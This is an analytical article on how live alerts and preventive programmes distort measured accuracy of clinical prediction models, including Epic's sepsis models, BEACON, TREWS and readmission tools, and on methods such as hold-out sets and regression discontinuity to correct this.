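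Comparing different types of order does not settle the question either. The AUROC was 0.53 for scores before the blood culture order and 0.61 for scores before the fluids order. The researchers suggest that a culture order is a strong sign of suspicion. But fewer than a third of patients with sepsis had an order for fluids, and about half of those orders came after the patient had met the criteria. Counting only scores before the fluids order shortened the window for only about one in seven patients with sepsis, so the AUROC could hardly have changed much.

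A hospital could test the model's dependence on antibiotic orders more directly by recomputing each score as if nobody had ordered any. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators can see the full formula and inputs on their own systems (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). The test would show how much antibiotic orders changed the scores, though other inputs could still reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

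An earlier cut-off does not always reduce measured accuracy so much. When Wong and colleagues applied a similar test to Epic's second model at four health systems, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

### Could live alerts explain the result?

The Michigan scores could also trigger alerts, which might have changed the patients' care. Kamran and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that it made little difference, because earlier work had found that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. They also cite an earlier study at the same hospital that excluded hospitalisations eligible for alerts and found similar accuracy.

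This evidence is indirect, and the earlier study's AUROC is comparable with the 0.62 measured before patients met the sepsis criteria, not with the 0.47. It is also somewhat reassuring that any error caused by the alerts probably made the model look better. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture, the high score came before the order and still counted in the model's favour. Alerts could have made the model look worse if prompt treatment prevented sepsis in many of the patients it flagged, but they would have had to be very effective, and there is no sign in the study that they were.

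### Other hospitals and Epic's reply

The earlier Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. It found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and its PPV was 12%. Singh attributed the difference in AUROC to Epic's definition of sepsis and its onset, and said Epic's own analysis was not wrong.

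Studies elsewhere also found that the score often rose late. At five Colorado hospitals, Bennett and colleagues, who included an Epic employee, measured an AUROC of 0.73 against diagnosis codes. But the score reached the threshold of 5 at a median of 7 hours after the first lactate test. This was partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments, so patients typically had no score for their first 7 hours in hospital.

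Schertz and colleagues studied 60,507 admissions at five North Carolina hospitals. To keep doctors' orders out of the score, they set a cut-off time 15 minutes before the first order for antimicrobial drugs or a blood culture. Among 1,324 admissions with sepsis not caused by Covid-19, the score had reached 8 by the cut-off in only 19.7%. It reached 8 later in another 65.5%, so most of the patients the model eventually flagged were already receiving attention. A simpler checklist, based on signs such as temperature and pulse, identified 43.3% by the cut-off, but it also flagged 58% of admissions without sepsis, compared with 27% for Epic's model.

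In two Houston emergency departments, the choice of time window changed the PPV fourfold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that 7.6% of patients with an alert developed sepsis within the next six hours. The figure rose to 31.4% when sepsis at any time during the hospital encounter was counted. In half the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. The alerts were live, so they may also have prompted some of the sepsis diagnoses that seemed to confirm them.

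When Wong and colleagues silently ran the first model and its successor side by side at the four health systems, the first model's AUROC for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Michigan's 0.62 is therefore a poor guide to what another hospital would measure. The first model's accuracy still matters because more than 100 organisations were using it in August 2025.

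Epic disputed the 2021 findings, telling Jercich, for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could not have changed the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Since the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each of them.

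The company told TechTarget (*Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*) that the model is meant to find patients who are harder to recognise, and that it can identify sepsis up to four hours before clinicians do. Given that purpose, it is right to measure the model's accuracy before clinicians recognise sepsis, though an average over all patients with sepsis can hide good results among the few whom doctors would miss.

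In response to the 2024 study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the model to cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and to give antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The best evidence of this kind comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, in which staff were shown the warning for some emergency patients and not for others. MetroHealth reports that the first group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

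An alert can have this benefit even if it is inaccurate before clinicians recognize sepsis. A doctor may already suspect sepsis but be busy with another patient, and an alert that arrives after the blood culture can still speed up antibiotics. At MetroHealth, pharmacists also worked with doctors to respond to the warnings, so the benefit may not carry over to hospitals that respond differently. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

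### BEACON and the age of a blood test

Removing antibiotic orders from a model's inputs would not remove every sign that doctors suspect sepsis. Worried doctors also repeat blood tests more often, so the time since the last test can indicate how worried they are.

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Its circulatory model combines many small decision trees and uses almost 600 features that describe how 25 clinical variables change over time. Circulatory failure means a lactate level above 2 mmol/L together with either low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation. The developers trained BEACON on records from more than 55,000 patients admitted between 2008 and 2019.

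BEACON computes new risk estimates every five minutes. The researchers logged each prediction, its inputs and any alarms it caused in a record format called MedLog. Over 114 days, this produced 223,840 records from 212 admissions.

They then looked at predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the score should have been high. The average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. They conclude that the model partly uses recent testing as a sign of clinical concern. This is dangerous because a worsening patient's score can fall just because nobody has repeated the test, and the low score may reassure a doctor.

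The developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it before deployment. They resampled their test data to imitate measurements at regular intervals, and accuracy changed only slightly. But they had labelled any time point with a missing lactate or blood pressure measurement as "ambiguous" and excluded it from training and testing. This removed the periods when lactate results were old, so they could not test how the model behaved then. In effect, the evaluation had selective labels, since a time point counted only if staff had taken the measurements that define the outcome.

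The live data don't prove that the age of the lactate result caused the low scores. Doctors may have left a long gap between tests because the patient looked stable, and a patient who deteriorates suddenly may have had normal blood pressure and few other warning signs beforehand. The comparison also includes only 72 patients. Because the log includes the model's inputs, the researchers could test the effect of the result's age by changing only that input and recomputing the scores.

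BEACON may also influence how often doctors test. Within four hours of a new circulatory alarm, the chance of another lactate test was 74%, compared with 60% after randomly chosen times without an alarm for the same patients. After adjustment for the time since the previous test, the testing rate was 1.84 times the usual rate. If the alarms prompted those tests, this is a feedback loop in which a high score leads to a new result, which helps keep later scores high. Patients with low scores get no such prompt, and their last results get older.

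Noori and colleagues caution that the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration that the model detected. The log comes from a randomised trial in which the unit alternates between periods with and without BEACON's alerts. If the hospital also computes scores during the periods without alerts, without showing them to doctors, it can compare how often doctors repeat the test after seen and unseen high scores.

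## Sepsis alerts judged while they are live

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, whereas the first version used a single weighted sum. Its training labels defined sepsis by organ dysfunction and suspected infection instead of billing codes. A hospital can retrain the model on its own past patients. The inputs still include medicines given and procedures, according to Dutta and colleagues, so clinicians' actions can affect the score.

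In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published an evaluation of this version at four American health systems, covering 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them involving sepsis. For each system they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's scale of 0 to 100.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | AUROC before clinical recognition | Sepsis cases left out |
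|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 0.80 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 0.82 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 0.89 | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 0.90 | 20% |

The last column covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then. Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage, so the researchers excluded these patients. Counting them as missed cases lowers sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to between 48% and 54% at the other three systems.

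Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUROCs and the shortest stays. Their patients without sepsis typically left after about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. When the researchers judged every score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to 0.75–0.86 and the PPV to 2–4%.

Before the study, all four systems had used the first model's alerts. During the study, clinicians saw the second model's alerts while the first model ran silently, so the study judged the second model on records that its own alerts could change.

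### Cases that an alert adds or prevents

The orders that follow an alert can turn a patient without an infection into a recorded case of sepsis, like the dehydrated surgical patient imagined earlier. Culture results usually take a day or more, so a patient who starts antibiotics as a precaution may well receive the second dose that the sepsis definition requires. The definition also accepts organ dysfunction from up to 48 hours before the suspected infection, so kidney damage from before the alert can count.

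Doctors often order blood cultures or antimicrobials for patients they do not consider septic. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* compares intensive-care doctors' working diagnoses with their patients' records. Where the doctors had diagnosed neither sepsis nor general inflammation, 18.3% of assessments came with a blood culture order and 12.4% with antimicrobial treatment. Doctors suspected an infection in 157 of the assessments without a sepsis diagnosis, and in 153 of these the patient had an organ-failure score of at least 2. Organ dysfunction is less common on ordinary wards, so a smaller share of orders there would lead to a recorded sepsis case.

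A shortage of blood-culture bottles in 2024 gives a rough idea of how closely sepsis counts follow culture orders. *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship* describes how a network used staff education and an electronic alert to discourage unnecessary cultures. Over 90 days, the number of patients with a culture fell by 34%, from 7,566 to 4,961, but the number diagnosed with sepsis fell by only 7%, from 2,322 to 2,160. That is about 6 fewer diagnoses for every 100 fewer patients cultured. A sepsis alert might add more than 6 diagnoses for every 100 additional patients cultured, because it selects sicker patients and also prompts antibiotics.

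Early treatment has the opposite effect because it stops some infections before any organ fails. Suppose a hospital's model triggers alerts for 1,000 patients, 150 of whom would have met the definition of sepsis without the alerts. The alerts prompt orders that cause another 60 patients to meet the definition, while early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the original 150. The log then contains 150 + 60 − 30 = 180 cases, so the measured PPV is 18%, although only 15% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis without the alerts.

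The analyst sees only the 180, which other combinations would produce equally well:

| Sepsis without the alert | Added by orders | Averted by treatment | Recorded cases | PPV for untreated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 30 | 180 | 15% |
| 180 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 18% |
| 120 | 60 | 0 | 180 | 12% |
| 240 | 20 | 80 | 180 | 24% |

The alerts had no effect in the second row, but in the last row they prevented a third of the sepsis among flagged patients, so the measured PPV there understates the model's accuracy.

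Wong and colleagues acknowledge the first of these effects. They write that alerts may have changed how often and when clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy.

Their test of accuracy before clinical recognition does not remove the problem. They dated recognition to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and counted only earlier scores. As in the Michigan study of the first model, a high score that prompts the first order therefore still counts in the model's favour. An AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 before recognition would show that the model was ahead of clinicians only if clinicians had come to suspect sepsis without its help. This concern is inferred from the study's design, but the time between score and order gives some idea of how much it matters. At Michigan, correctly flagged patients typically crossed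 the threshold 7.1 hours before the first order, which is a long delay for a response to an alert. At Emory the median was 1.4 hours, and for a quarter of these patients it was 36 minutes or less, so more of the orders there could have been responses to alerts.

### What a steady number of cases can show

Wong and colleagues argue that the alerts did little to distort their results. One of their two reasons is that sepsis was about as common after the second model's launch as before it, with no significant difference at the study sites.

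This is better evidence than it may seem, because only the net effect on the number of cases matters for PPV. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction for models whose alerts prevent the outcomes they predict:

PPV for untreated outcomes = recorded PPV − (change in the outcome rate caused by the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

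The formula assumes that the model affects only the patients it flags. Ansari and colleagues were considering prevented outcomes, but the formula also works for added ones. If the 1,000 alerts in the example came from 10,000 patients, the model flagged 10% of patients and the alerts raised the sepsis rate by 30 in 10,000, or 0.3 percentage points. Dividing 0.3 points by 10% gives 3 points, and subtracting those from the recorded 18% gives the correct PPV of 15%. If the alerts had added 30 cases and averted 30, the sepsis rate would not have changed and the recorded PPV would have been right, even though a fifth of the cases counted in it would not have existed without the alerts.

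Comparing the new rate with the historical one is a weak test because clinicians were already seeing the first model's alerts before the launch. The historical rate therefore included any cases those alerts had added or prevented. If the old alerts added a net 30 cases and the new ones also add 30, the rate stays level while the PPV is 3 points too high. The steady rate is evidence that the two sets of alerts had similar net effects, but it does not show that either effect was small.

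Wong and colleagues' second reason is that the hospitals changed only one thing in their procedures, the model that set off the alert, so clinicians were less likely to change their behaviour than if the alerts had been new. That is reasonable, but it also means that any habit of ordering cultures after an alert probably continued.

A result that is not statistically significant also doesn't rule out a modest change. The Oregon hospital recorded 2,326 cases. If its historical period contained about as many, a change of roughly 6% in the number of cases could have gone undetected. If all the extra cases were among flagged patients, the measured PPV of 26% should have been about 24%.

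Other events can also hide an effect. Emory's data come from August and September 2024, during the bottle shortage. *Structure and Leadership of Antibiotic Stewardship Programs in post-acute care* (Ryder, Freed and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic hospital that introduced an alert against repeat cultures on 12 August 2024. If Emory's doctors were also saving bottles, fewer patients would have met a definition that requires a culture, and this could have offset the cases that the sepsis alerts added. Ansari and colleagues warn that a historical rate is a sound baseline only if nothing else has changed, which is rarely true in a hospital.

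### Is the silent model a fair comparison?

In the same study, the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The second model did better on every measure, at every threshold and at all four systems. Because both models scored the same patients over the same months, differences in season or patient mix cannot explain the gap.

The alerts could still have widened the measured gap between the two models. A patient might score high on the second model and low on the first. If the alert prompts a culture and antibiotics, the patient meets the definition, which counts as a correct prediction for the second model and a missed case for the first. Had neither model been live, nobody might have placed the orders, and the first model's low score would have been correct. A prevented case has the reverse effect, since it counts as a false alarm for the second model and a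 correct low score for the first.

A rough calculation shows how large this bias could be. Suppose a live model and a silent model each have an AUROC of 0.80, and the live model's alerts create 10% of the recorded cases. If the live model ranks those added cases above 95% of patients without sepsis, its AUROC rises to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.815. If the silent model ranks them no better than chance, its AUROC falls to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.77, which leaves a gap of 0.045 between two equally accurate models.

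Wong and colleagues report ranges that differ by 0.17 at the lower end and 0.08 at the upper end. On the same assumptions, the alerts could produce gaps that large only if they created 18% to 38% of all recorded sepsis cases, net of any they prevented. The 38% figure is hard to believe because it would mean the alerts created most of the cases among flagged patients. The second model is probably better than the first, but its lead could be smaller than measured.

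The comparison favours the second model in two further ways. One is that it excludes patients who met the definition in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded these patients because of a limitation that only the second model had, and did so for both models to keep the groups identical.

The other is that each system had tuned the second model to its own patients, while the first model's weights were fixed. The study therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the tuning, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model would perform without tuning. A hospital choosing between the two products may still reasonably want to compare them as they would be used.

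Tuning may also have carried the effects of the old alerts into the new model. The systems had been using the first model's alerts before the switch, so some of the historical records they used for tuning probably date from that time. If the old alerts often fired for patients with a fast pulse after surgery, and the resulting orders led to sepsis diagnoses for some of them, the tuned model would learn that such patients tend to have sepsis and would flag them too. The new alerts would prompt the same orders, and the records would appear to confirm the prediction. If the old alerts had instead prevented sepsis in some kinds of patient, the tuned model would learn that those patients were at low risk. This is an inference, and nobody has measured how strong the effect was. Checking the model against the same definition at the same hospital would not reveal it, because the training and test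 labels would share the error.

Wong and colleagues say it would have been ideal to run both models silently at the same time. The hospitals could not do this because they relied on the alerts for patient care.

### Hospitals that ran the second model silently

Two health systems in Massachusetts tested the second model before showing it to clinicians. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues used a locally trained version and measured an AUROC of 0.89 for the same type of sepsis definition, with a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity. At Tufts Medicine, Tuttle and colleagues used the version that Epic supplies without local tuning. They measured an AUROC of 0.86 from patients' highest scores, and a PPV of 14.5% at 62% sensitivity.

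PPV depends on how common sepsis is, so specificity is easier to compare between hospitals. Specificity was between 83% and 96% at the four systems with live alerts. The silent results fall within that range, at 88% for Tufts and what works out to about 93% for Mass General Brigham. If live alerts were creating a large share of the cases they predicted, the live figures should tend to be higher than the silent ones, and they are not. The comparison is loose because patients and methods differed between the studies, and Tufts used a simpler measure of organ dysfunction. This comparison could easily miss an inflation of a few hundredths in AUROC.

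One result does differ sharply, which is how much the AUROC falls when only scores from before the first lactate order are counted. It fell from 0.89 to 0.75 in the study by Dutta and colleagues, but by no more than 0.02 at the four systems with live alerts. Live alerts could explain the difference, since an alert that prompts a lactate test ensures that the high score comes before the order. Where alerts are silent, doctors order the test when they become worried, perhaps before the score has risen.

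But the AUROC did not show such a fall at Mass General Brigham when the researchers used the first culture or intravenous antibiotic order as the cut-off, and alerts ought to affect those orders too. The two teams may also have handled patients without a lactate test differently. At Mass General Brigham, average precision (a summary of PPV across thresholds) rose from 0.24 to 0.38 as the AUROC fell, which suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients left after the restriction. If so, the change in patients could explain much of the fall in AUROC.

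A hospital with live alerts could test their effect by withholding some of them at random. In the constructed example, there would be 180 cases among 1,000 patients whose alerts were shown and 150 among 1,000 similar patients whose alerts were withheld, giving an untreated PPV of 15% and a net effect of 30 extra cases. This comparison would not show that the alerts had added 60 cases and averted 30. To estimate those numbers, doctors would have to review the notes of both groups without knowing whose alerts had been shown, and judge which patients really had an infection that was damaging their organs.

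Withholding a sepsis alert is harder to justify than withholding advice to skip a blood test, because the patient may miss early treatment. Ansari and colleagues note that it becomes even harder to justify once clinicians rely on the model and its use has become standard care.

### Counting deaths instead of correct alerts

Instead of measuring accuracy, researchers can test whether patients do better when the alerts are live. Deaths are recorded whether or not anyone orders a culture, so an alert cannot create a death record by prompting a test, as it can a sepsis diagnosis. Researchers still need a suitable comparison group.

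*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of Epic's model, compares inpatients in one health system before and after clinicians could see the scores. This is a quasi-experiment, in which events rather than random assignment determine the groups. The earlier period ran from 3 June 2023 to 20 August 2024 and included 86,884 encounters. The later one ran from 21 August to 26 December 2024 and included 14,254. The researchers trained models on the earlier patients to predict what would have happened to the later patients without the alerts.

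| Outcome in the later period | Expected without alerts | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Antibiotic use | 47.04% | 43.52% |

The researchers conclude that the model had a positive net benefit, but the reduction in deaths is too large for the alerts to explain convincingly. The reduction amounts to a third of all expected inpatient deaths, including those from cancer, strokes and heart disease. Since sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death in which sepsis played a part.

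A change in the patients could explain much of it. Encounters fell from about 195 a day in the earlier period to 111 in the later one, a drop large enough to suggest that the hospitals were admitting or recording a different group of people. The later period also left out January and February, when respiratory infections are common, and overlapped with the shortage of culture bottles. Predictions based on earlier patients can adjust for differences that appear in the records, such as age, but not for unrecorded ones. The study had no comparison hospital without the alerts over the same months, so it could not show whether deaths were falling anyway.

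The fall in antibiotic use is also surprising for an alert meant to prompt treatment. Low scores may have reassured doctors enough to withhold unnecessary antibiotics, or the later patients may have had fewer infections. Sepsis was less common in the later period, which is consistent with either explanation, or with doctors ordering fewer cultures.

Adams and colleagues (2022) evaluated another sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), by comparing patients within the same period. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews this study along with eight others. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and prompted clinicians to confirm each alert. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, the study compared those whose alert a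 clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest.

After adjustment for recorded differences, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

Every patient in the study had an alert, so it compares prompt responses with late or absent ones. Taj and colleagues rate it at serious risk of bias because prompt confirmation may depend on how the illness is developing, how clear the diagnosis is and how many staff are on duty. A patient with fever and an obvious urinary infection is easy to recognise and treat. A patient with cancer and several possible causes of low blood pressure may wait longer for confirmation and be more likely to die whatever the doctors do. A short-staffed ward may be slow both to confirm alerts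 and to provide other care. If clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, however, that could bias the comparison against prompt responses.

Even without such bias, the 3.3 points would measure the benefit of acting promptly on an alert. The benefit of installing TREWS would be smaller if many of the doctors who promptly confirmed alerts would have recognised sepsis just as quickly without them.

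Comparing deaths only among patients with sepsis can also mislead, because an alert can change which patients are counted as having sepsis. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments, before and after the launch of a model called COMPOSER. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected, a relative reduction of 17%, which implies an expected rate of about 11.2%. Suppose that for every 100 patients who would have met the sepsis definition anyway, the alerts prompted orders that caused 26 milder cases to meet it too, and 2% of those patients died. Mortality in the enlarged group would fall from 11.2% to 9.3% even if the alerts saved no one. There is no evidence that the alerts added that many cases, but the reported reduction does not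 rule it out. Dutta and colleagues raise the same concern about an earlier before-and-after study of Epic's first model.

The randomised trial at MetroHealth provides a better comparison, though it tested the first model. Taj and colleagues rate the trial at low risk of bias. They report that the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for those in the group without it.

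The trial also allows a rough check on whether the alerts increased recorded sepsis. It analysed 285 patients with sepsis in the alert group and 313 in the other group. If equal numbers of emergency patients were assigned to each group, the alerts are unlikely to have increased recorded sepsis by more than about 7%, and may have reduced it by as much as 22%.

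## Preventive programmes that make a good model look worse

The orders doctors place after a sepsis alert can cause a case to be recorded as well as prevent one. Readmission is a simpler outcome because it is defined by whether a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, and a nurse's phone call isn't part of that definition. The distortion comes mainly from readmissions that the programme prevents.

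Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, runs such a programme at 21 hospitals in northern California. It automatically enrols patients at discharge if a model puts their risk of readmission or death within 30 days above 25%. Marafino, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, counted 80,424 patients assigned to it by the end of 2018 and estimated that it lowered their readmission rate by 2.5 percentage points, which would mean about 2,000 prevented readmissions. Each prevented readmission appears in the records as a high score followed by no readmission, which an analyst would count as a false alarm.

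### The better the programme, the worse the figures

A hypothetical hospital discharges 1,000 patients. Its model flags 100 of them, 40% of whom would return without help. The other 900 have a 5% risk of returning. Nurses call only the flagged patients.

| | No calls | Calls prevent a tenth of flagged patients' readmissions | Calls prevent half | Calls prevent all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, readmitted | 40 | 36 | 20 | 0 |
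| Flagged, not readmitted | 60 | 64 | 80 | 100 |
| Not flagged, readmitted | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Not flagged, not readmitted | 855 | 855 | 855 | 855 |
| PPV | 40% | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 44% | 31% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The nurses prevented 40 readmissions by following the model's scores, but the AUROC in the last column is below 0.5, so the model seems to rank patients slightly backwards.

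Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in 2019 in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. When a good model directs help to the right patients, the help weakens the link between their risk factors and the outcome, so the model appears to degrade. The more effective the model and the intervention, the faster this happens. Hospitals that notice the decline usually refit the model to recent records, but Lenert and colleagues warn that this may not be the best response. If flagged patients have a 40% risk of readmission and the calls prevent half of their readmissions, a refitted model would put their risk at 20%. Under Kaiser's 25% rule they would no longer qualify for a call, and their risk would return to 40%.

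Real programmes are much less effective than that. In a trial at the University of Michigan, 19.3% of patients who received no call were readmitted, compared with 17.4% of those who received one, a relative reduction of about a tenth. At Kaiser, the reduction near the threshold was also roughly a tenth. Judging by the second column, an effect of this size would lower AUROC by only one or two hundredths. A hospital whose AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after it introduces calls should look for another cause.

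A small distortion can matter when a hospital compares the live model with a rival. Suppose that 100 patients have a 40% risk of readmission, another 100 have a 35% risk and the remaining 800 have a 5% risk. The live model flags the 40% group and the rival flags the 35% group. Without calls, the live model would have an AUROC of 0.640 and the rival 0.615. If calls prevent a tenth of the readmissions among the patients the live model flags, its lead shrinks from 0.025 to 0.005. If they prevent half, the live model scores 0.56 and the rival 0.65, and the hospital may replace the better model with the worse one.

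### Predicting what would happen without the programme

Lenert and colleagues proposed building the interventions into the model. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied the same year in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*. They agreed about the problem but thought this remedy insufficient. They argued that a model that guides treatment should predict the "treatment-naïve" risk, meaning the patient's risk if nobody intervenes. Otherwise it will classify some high-risk patients as low-risk because similar patients received help in the past. Clinicians can compare the untreated risk with the predicted risk under each available intervention.

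Adding treatment to a model as one more input does not achieve this, because treated patients differ from untreated ones. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Escobar, Flagg and colleagues, 2025) used later Kaiser records to study patients below the 25% threshold, whom the programme did not normally cover. Case managers had nevertheless referred 4,113 of them. Of these, 12.5% returned or died within 30 days, compared with 9.9% of those not referred. After adjustment for recorded differences, the referred patients still had a 15% higher risk. A model with referral as an ordinary input would therefore estimate that the programme raises patients' risk.

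Kaiser then randomised 9,959 patients of this kind. In the group assigned to the programme, 7.7% were readmitted, against 8.2% in the other group. The risk ratio was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07), so the benefit is uncertain, but a 15% increase is unlikely. The case managers had presumably picked patients who worried them for reasons missing from the data.

Drugs for high blood pressure cause the same difficulty. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that prediction models commonly give these drugs a coefficient with the wrong sign, as if the drugs raised risk. A developer can set the coefficient to the drug's causal effect, but the model then predicts less accurately, because the coefficient no longer accounts for other differences between patients who take the drug and those who don't. If too much accuracy is lost, the paper proposes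 using two components. One predicts risk at the patient's first assessment, given the treatment they already receive, and the other adjusts that risk for any later change in treatment.

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues doubt that modelling alone can solve the problem. Hospitals, particularly in the UK, often cannot record which treatments a score led to, and a surgeon may not be able to say how much a score influenced the decision to operate. Chislett and colleagues recommend a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors do not see the score. Developers then update the model using only data from this group.

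Sperrin and colleagues want to estimate a patient's risk without the intervention. A hold-out set measures something slightly different, the risk under ordinary care without the model, because doctors who see no score can still treat patients on their own judgement. The two risks are nearly the same when the intervention is a phone call that nobody would make without a flag. They differ more for QRISK3, a British model of ten-year cardiovascular risk that helps doctors decide whom to offer statins, because many doctors would prescribe statins to some of these patients without seeing a score.

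### Why the untreated patients cannot stand in for the treated

Excluding everyone who had a call from the analysis does not solve the problem of prevented outcomes. In the first example, it leaves 900 patients with the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the model's true accuracy. It also leaves no flagged patients, so PPV cannot be calculated.

AUROC also falls for a model with finer scores, though by less. Suppose the model could also divide the 900 into 450 patients with a 2% risk and 450 with an 8% risk. Its AUROC across all 1,000 patients would be 0.78 without calls. Among the 900 it is 0.66, because dropping the treated patients removes the easiest comparisons, those between patients at 40% risk and patients at 2%.

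Inverse probability weighting cannot correct for the missing patients when a hospital gives the intervention to everyone above a fixed score, as many do. An example is a score above 10 on the LACE index, which gives points for length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. Because every patient above the cut-off is treated, there are no untreated outcomes to weight in that group. The patients below it are all untreated, so each keeps a weight of one and the AUROC stays at 0.66.

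Some flagged patients do not get their call. They may be hard to reach, or a case manager may have decided that they already have enough help at home. Weighting up the patients who were not called to represent all flagged patients would assume that these reasons are unrelated to the risk of readmission.

### Pausing, randomising or comparing at the threshold

The hospital can stop the calls for a while and record what happens. Every patient then has an untreated outcome, so the AUROC needs no correction. But four more of every 100 flagged patients will be readmitted during the pause if calls prevent a tenth of readmissions, and 20 more if they prevent half. Chen and colleagues also object that an established programme has its own staff, whom the hospital would have to send home or move to other work. The pause must also be long enough to cover a representative mix of patients, since a month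 in winter may differ from the rest of the year.

A randomised control group that withholds calls from half the flagged patients does half the harm of withholding them from all. Staff can keep working by calling other patients instead, but those calls prevent fewer readmissions. If a call halves a patient's risk of readmission, moving 50 calls from patients at 40% risk to patients at 5% causes ten readmissions and prevents about one.

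Michigan's trial randomised an existing service, and the university's review board classed the trial as quality improvement and did not require patients' consent. Chislett and colleagues find consent harder to dismiss. A patient in a hold-out set goes without a useful score mainly for the benefit of future patients, which is an ethical reason to ask for consent. But volunteers differ from other patients, so a model updated on their data may be less accurate for everyone else. Consent also would not justify exposing volunteers to serious harm.

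Chislett and colleagues also consider randomising whole hospitals or districts. Doctors could then use every tool available to them for each patient, but care would depend on where a patient lives, and a few districts may not represent the country. They conclude that a simple random sample is best for the population as a whole, because without one the model's errors can keep accumulating. Their argument is strongest when the individual loses little. If a call prevents a tenth of readmissions, a patient at 40% risk who doesn't receive one has about a 4% chance of being readmitted as a result. The argument is much weaker for a sepsis alert, where a delay can be fatal.

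The control group in Kaiser's trial fell short for this purpose in two ways. Case managers could override the lottery, so some control patients received the programme. The trial also included only patients below the 25% threshold, which was easy to justify because they were not normally offered the programme. But all the high-risk patients continued to receive it, so their untreated outcomes were still missing.

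An evaluator can estimate the programme's effect without changing care by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold. Patients with predicted risks of 24% and 26% are nearly alike, but only those at 26% are enrolled, so a sudden drop in readmissions at 25% is probably due to the programme. Using this method, called a regression discontinuity design, Marafino and colleagues estimated a reduction of 2.7 percentage points near the threshold (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 3.2). An evaluator can add this back to the recorded rate to check the model's calibration there. If patients with a predicted risk of 26% were readmitted at a rate of 23.3%, their untreated rate would have been about 26%, as predicted.

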